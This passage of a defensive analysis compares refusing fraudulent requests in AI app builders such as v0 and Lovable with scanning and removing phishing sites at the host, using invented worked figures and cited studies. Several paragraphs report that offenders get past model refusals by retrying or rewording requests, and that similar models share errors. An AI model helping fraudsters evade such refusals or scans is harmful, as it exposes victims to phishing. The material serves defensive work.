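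Builders could also introduce a new control at different times and compare their phishing counts. A fall of 500 phishing sites a month at the first builder and a rise of 450 at the others would suggest that nearly all the abuse had moved. A rise of only 50 would suggest that most of it had stopped, provided the builders also checked for growth in kits and self-hosted sites and found little. Lovable's new checks in July 2025 allowed such a comparison, but the published counts for that period use different methods and don't cover the same builders before and after the change.

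## Which stops more fraud: refusing at generation or policing at the host?

Refusing requests and policing hosted sites each miss some fraud completely. A fraudster whom v0 refuses can write the page with another tool and upload it to Vercel, and one who gets a page from v0 can take the code to a different host, where Vercel can't remove it. Policing the host probably stops more fraud, mainly because retrying a refused request is much easier than replacing a removed site. But that holds only if the host finds most sites within a few hours, and no builder has published the figures needed to compare the two approaches.

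### How the two compare

| | Refusing the request | Policing at the host |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The request, the chat and the draft code | The finished site, its traffic, its account and where its data goes |
| Timing | Before the site exists | At publication or later |
| Typical miss | A request that sounds ordinary | A site that hides its purpose or sends visitors elsewhere |
| Cost of another try | Seconds, often free | A new site, and perhaps a new account and new messages |
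| Who suffers from a false positive | A customer, who can reword the request | A business and its customers, until someone reviews the appeal |

When either control misses a fraud, the victims and the imitated company bear the cost.

An offender can often try again with almost no effort. Unit 42 saw attackers use a builder that didn't verify an email address or phone number before publishing a site, so a banned user could have started again at once. DeHarty points out that replacing a hosted site can also be easy.

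Removing a scam site hurts its operators more after they have sent out links to it, but by then some people have typed in their card numbers. If a publish-time scan had blocked the fake UPS page before its operators sent any messages, they would have lost a page and perhaps an account. If Lovable had removed it after they sent nearly 3,500 messages, every link in those messages would have stopped working.

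Filtering requests also produces more false positives than scanning sites at the same error rate, because a builder handles many more requests than sites. If a customer sends 40 requests while building an honest shop, and the filter wrongly blocks one honest request in 1,000, the customer has about a 4% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. A scan with the same error rate would have a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging the shop each time the customer published it. But a mistaken refusal is usually easier to put right than a wrongly flagged site.

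### Three routes and 1,000 attempts

Of 1,000 hypothetical fraud attempts involving a company like Vercel, which writes sites and also hosts code from elsewhere, 600 use both the company's builder and its hosting. Another 200 use only its hosting, for sites made elsewhere, perhaps from a phishing kit. In the other 200, the offender makes the site with the builder but exports the code to another host.

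Suppose the builder refuses half of the fraudulent requests it receives, and its scan catches 80% of the fraudulent sites it hosts. These figures are invented. The table shows how many attempts the builder would stop if each offender tried once.

| Route | Attempts | Refusal alone | Scan alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made and hosted there | 600 | 300 | 480 | 540 |
| Made elsewhere, hosted there | 200 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
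| Made there, exported | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 640 | 800 |

On the first route, refusals stop 300 attempts, and the scan then catches 240 of the 300 sites that offenders still manage to make.

The scan's lead comes entirely from its higher success rate, because each control examines 800 attempts. If refusals worked 80% of the time and the scan 50%, the totals would be reversed. The result also depends on how many offenders upload outside code or export their own. If nobody uploaded outside code and 400 of the 1,000 offenders exported theirs, refusals at 50% would stop 500 attempts and the scan at 80% would stop 480.

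Nobody knows what share of scam sites AI app builders generate. Of the 98 fake captcha pages that Trend Micro counted in 2025, 55 were on Vercel and Netlify, which host code written anywhere, so an AI builder may never have had the chance to refuse to generate them. Such counts can also miss sites that were generated with a builder and then exported to another host.

The example also counts a site as stopped once the scan finds it, even if it has already had victims. At the arrival rates estimated from *Sunrise to Sunset*, removing 640 sites about five hours after their first victims would spare roughly as many people as refusing to generate 400. Refusal would spare more people if removal took longer.

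### When offenders try again

Refusal looks much weaker once offenders can repeat their requests. If each request has an independent 50% chance of refusal and an offender tries three times, the builder will refuse all three requests only one time in eight. Refusal would then stop 100 of the 800 attempts instead of 400.

In the table's middle column, offenders make up to three requests but publish only once. In the last column, they get three complete tries, each with one request and one publication.

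| Attempts stopped out of 1,000 | One try | Three requests, one publication | Three complete tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal alone | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Scan alone | 640 | 640 | 410 |
| Both | 800 | 680 | 565 |

Repeated attempts weaken the scan too, but each one requires publishing another site, and the host can close the account after the first. If the builder likewise held an account for review after two refusals, and the offender couldn't easily open another, refusals would stop 200 of the 800 attempts instead of 100.

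Treating each try as independent probably underestimates how well refusals work against an offender who just resends the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each under different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same outcome (refusal, partial help or full help). For most requests, repeating the same words made no difference. If a builder always refused the same half of fraudulent requests, refusals would still stop 400 even if the offender tried each request three times.

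Larsen found that answers varied most for borderline requests, especially those for copyrighted text. A request for an ordinary-looking login page is also borderline, so a builder's answers may vary more than those figures suggest. Offenders can also change their requests. Ji and colleagues reworded most of their requests and got some output from the models for almost 97% of them, so refusals might stop even fewer than 100 against a persistent offender.

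### When both controls miss the same sites

The total of 800 assumes that the scan catches 80% of the sites that get past the request filter, the same rate as for other sites. The scan alone would miss 120 of the 600 sites on the first route. The company would stop 740 attempts overall if refusals stopped none of those 120, and 860 if they stopped all of them. Even in the worst case, adding refusals to the scan stops 100 more attempts, all of them exported sites that the scan never checks.

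Littlewood and Strigini (2004) explain in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than that, although combining them still improved reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe a better approach, in which designers make each layer of defence especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others.

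If an app builder uses similar language models to judge requests and finished sites, both checks could make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

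The 60% can't be used directly in the example because it doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same question, and it comes from exam questions rather than phishing pages. It is still a reason to give the scan different evidence, such as where a form sends passwords, instead of asking a second model to read the same text.

In Ji and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 was slightly stricter about the brand that the logo detector handled worse. The model refused about 8% of requests to imitate Wells Fargo and none of those to imitate Facebook. The detector flagged only 35% of the model's Wells Fargo pages, compared with 87.5% of its Facebook pages. An app builder could do this deliberately by tightening its request filter for the brands its scanner often misses.

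### Has anyone measured them together?

No platform or study has published how much fraud the two controls stop together on a working builder. The closest substitute combines Ji and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1. The model refused 97 of 2,072 requests, and the logo detector flagged 1,320 of the 1,975 pages the model produced. Together, they would have stopped 68% of the attempts, and the detector would have caught nearly all of those. But the study didn't involve a builder or a host, which could also have checked the accounts and the server code.

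Lovable has published a figure for each control, but Andriushchenko's counts of blocked projects and removed sites may include the same offenders, since Lovable could have blocked someone's first five projects and taken down the sixth. Vercel's figures cover phishing on its hosting but not v0's refusals.

Academic work has a similar gap. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against AI-written phishing, groups them by whether they apply to the request, to the finished text or at the recipient's end. It covers messages and web addresses but not site hosting.

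To measure how much fraud each approach stops, an app builder would have to trace each confirmed fraud through its records to find out who wrote and hosted the site, how many requests the builder refused first, whether the scan flagged the site, and how many people visited before it was removed.

### What each can do alone

Refusal is the only control that always applies before anyone visits the site. It is also the builder's best chance to stop an exported site, because the builder can't take down a page on another company's server.

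Builders could also check sites at export. When a customer downloads the code or sends it to GitHub, the builder can still search the finished files for a bank's logo or a known destination for stolen data. If this caught half of the 100 exported sites that refusals miss in the example, the total would rise from 800 to 850. An offender could still change the code afterwards. The check would also have to be quick, because honest customers export their work all the time.

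The host's advantage is that it can judge a site by what it does instead of relying on what the customer said it was for. It can also catch phishing kits that no AI builder wrote, as well as pages made with the copies of v0 that De la Hoz found on GitHub, if the offender uploads them to a host that checks.

A host can also remove a site it previously accepted. If 40 customers complain that a shop never sent their trainers, the host can take the shop down, whereas the app builder had to decide whether to generate the site before there was any evidence of fraud.

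### Private projects and small builders

Both controls require the builder to read customers' work, which some customers will reasonably dislike. A start-up may have described an unannounced product in the chat, or a support group its members' problems. This objection applies at least as strongly to checking requests as to scanning sites, because the chat is private while a published page is already open to visitors.

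Inspecting server functions and databases requires more care than inspecting public pages. A builder can have software check the code and let staff open a private project only after an alert, with a record of who looked and why. It can also search private projects for the exact Telegram account used in a confirmed fraud, which reveals very little about projects that don't contain it. But a government could demand that the builder use the same search to find a protest group's name. Publishing how often it runs these searches and why would make misuse easier to notice but wouldn't rule it out.

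A host that buys scans from an outside company such as Guardio has to decide how much to share. Sharing only the public page would protect customers' code but make cloaking more effective.

Small builders would have less of this work to do, because much of it shrinks with the number of customers. If customers published 1,000 sites a day and a scan wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, staff would have about ten false alarms to review, which would take less than an hour at five minutes each. The fixed costs are harder to avoid, since someone has to maintain the scanner and be available at night. If a new site is flagged overnight, a small builder can hide it until morning, because a mistake would delay a launch but not close a working business. It can also buy scanning from a company like Guardio and receive abuse reports through Netcraft's free service for providers.

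If a small app builder can afford only one control beyond its language model's built-in refusals, scanning sites at publication is probably the better choice, unless most of its customers host their sites elsewhere.

### How each control can improve the other

A refusal can help the host even if the offender eventually gets a page. In the earlier example, 500 of the 100,000 sites published in a day were fraudulent, and the detector caught 95% of the frauds but wrongly flagged 1% of the honest sites. As a result, only about a third of the sites it flagged were fraudulent.

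Now suppose the builder had recently refused a request from half of the offenders and from 1% of the honest customers. Those accounts would have published 250 fraudulent sites and 995 honest ones. The detector would flag about 238 of the fraudulent sites and 10 of the honest ones, so 96% of the flagged sites would be fraudulent. The host could hide them immediately and review them afterwards. The benefit would be smaller if the same honest customers tended to trigger both checks. For example, a shop that mentions PayPal might do so.

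After a confirmed takedown, the builder should look for related sites. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a retail scam, found by the internet security company Akamai, that used more than 1,200 lookalike domains with the same IP address, code and payment-page designs. A shared IP address would mean little on a builder, because honest sites share it too, but investigators could use the code and payment pages to find the other sites. In a ticket scam, several sites sent payment details to the same collection system, so removing one site left the others working. Since replacements can appear within hours, the builder should also check new projects for the same code and data destinations.

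Using one caught site to find the offender's others can make up for a weak scan. Suppose an offender runs ten sites and the scan has a 20% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the scan has an 89% chance of catching at least one, which could lead the builder to the others. Sites made from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance would be lower.

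The builder should also check the account behind the site. It can hold the account's other new sites for review and ask for stronger proof of identity before allowing more. Vercel recorded an account restriction in 43% of its phishing cases but didn't report whether the offenders in the other cases could still use their accounts.

Lovable matched Proofpoint's reports to a group of sites it had already found, Vercel can block specific content from its platform, and Cloudflare bases its rules on past decisions. None of the three has described using a takedown to improve the filter on requests. An app builder could do this by finding the chat that produced each confirmed phishing site and testing whether a revised filter would have refused the request without increasing the number of honest customers it blocks.

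If the builder adjusts its generation filter using only the sites its hosting scan has caught, both controls will improve against the same frauds and keep missing the others. The most useful examples are sites that got past both controls and that the builder learned of only because a bank, a security firm or a victim complained.
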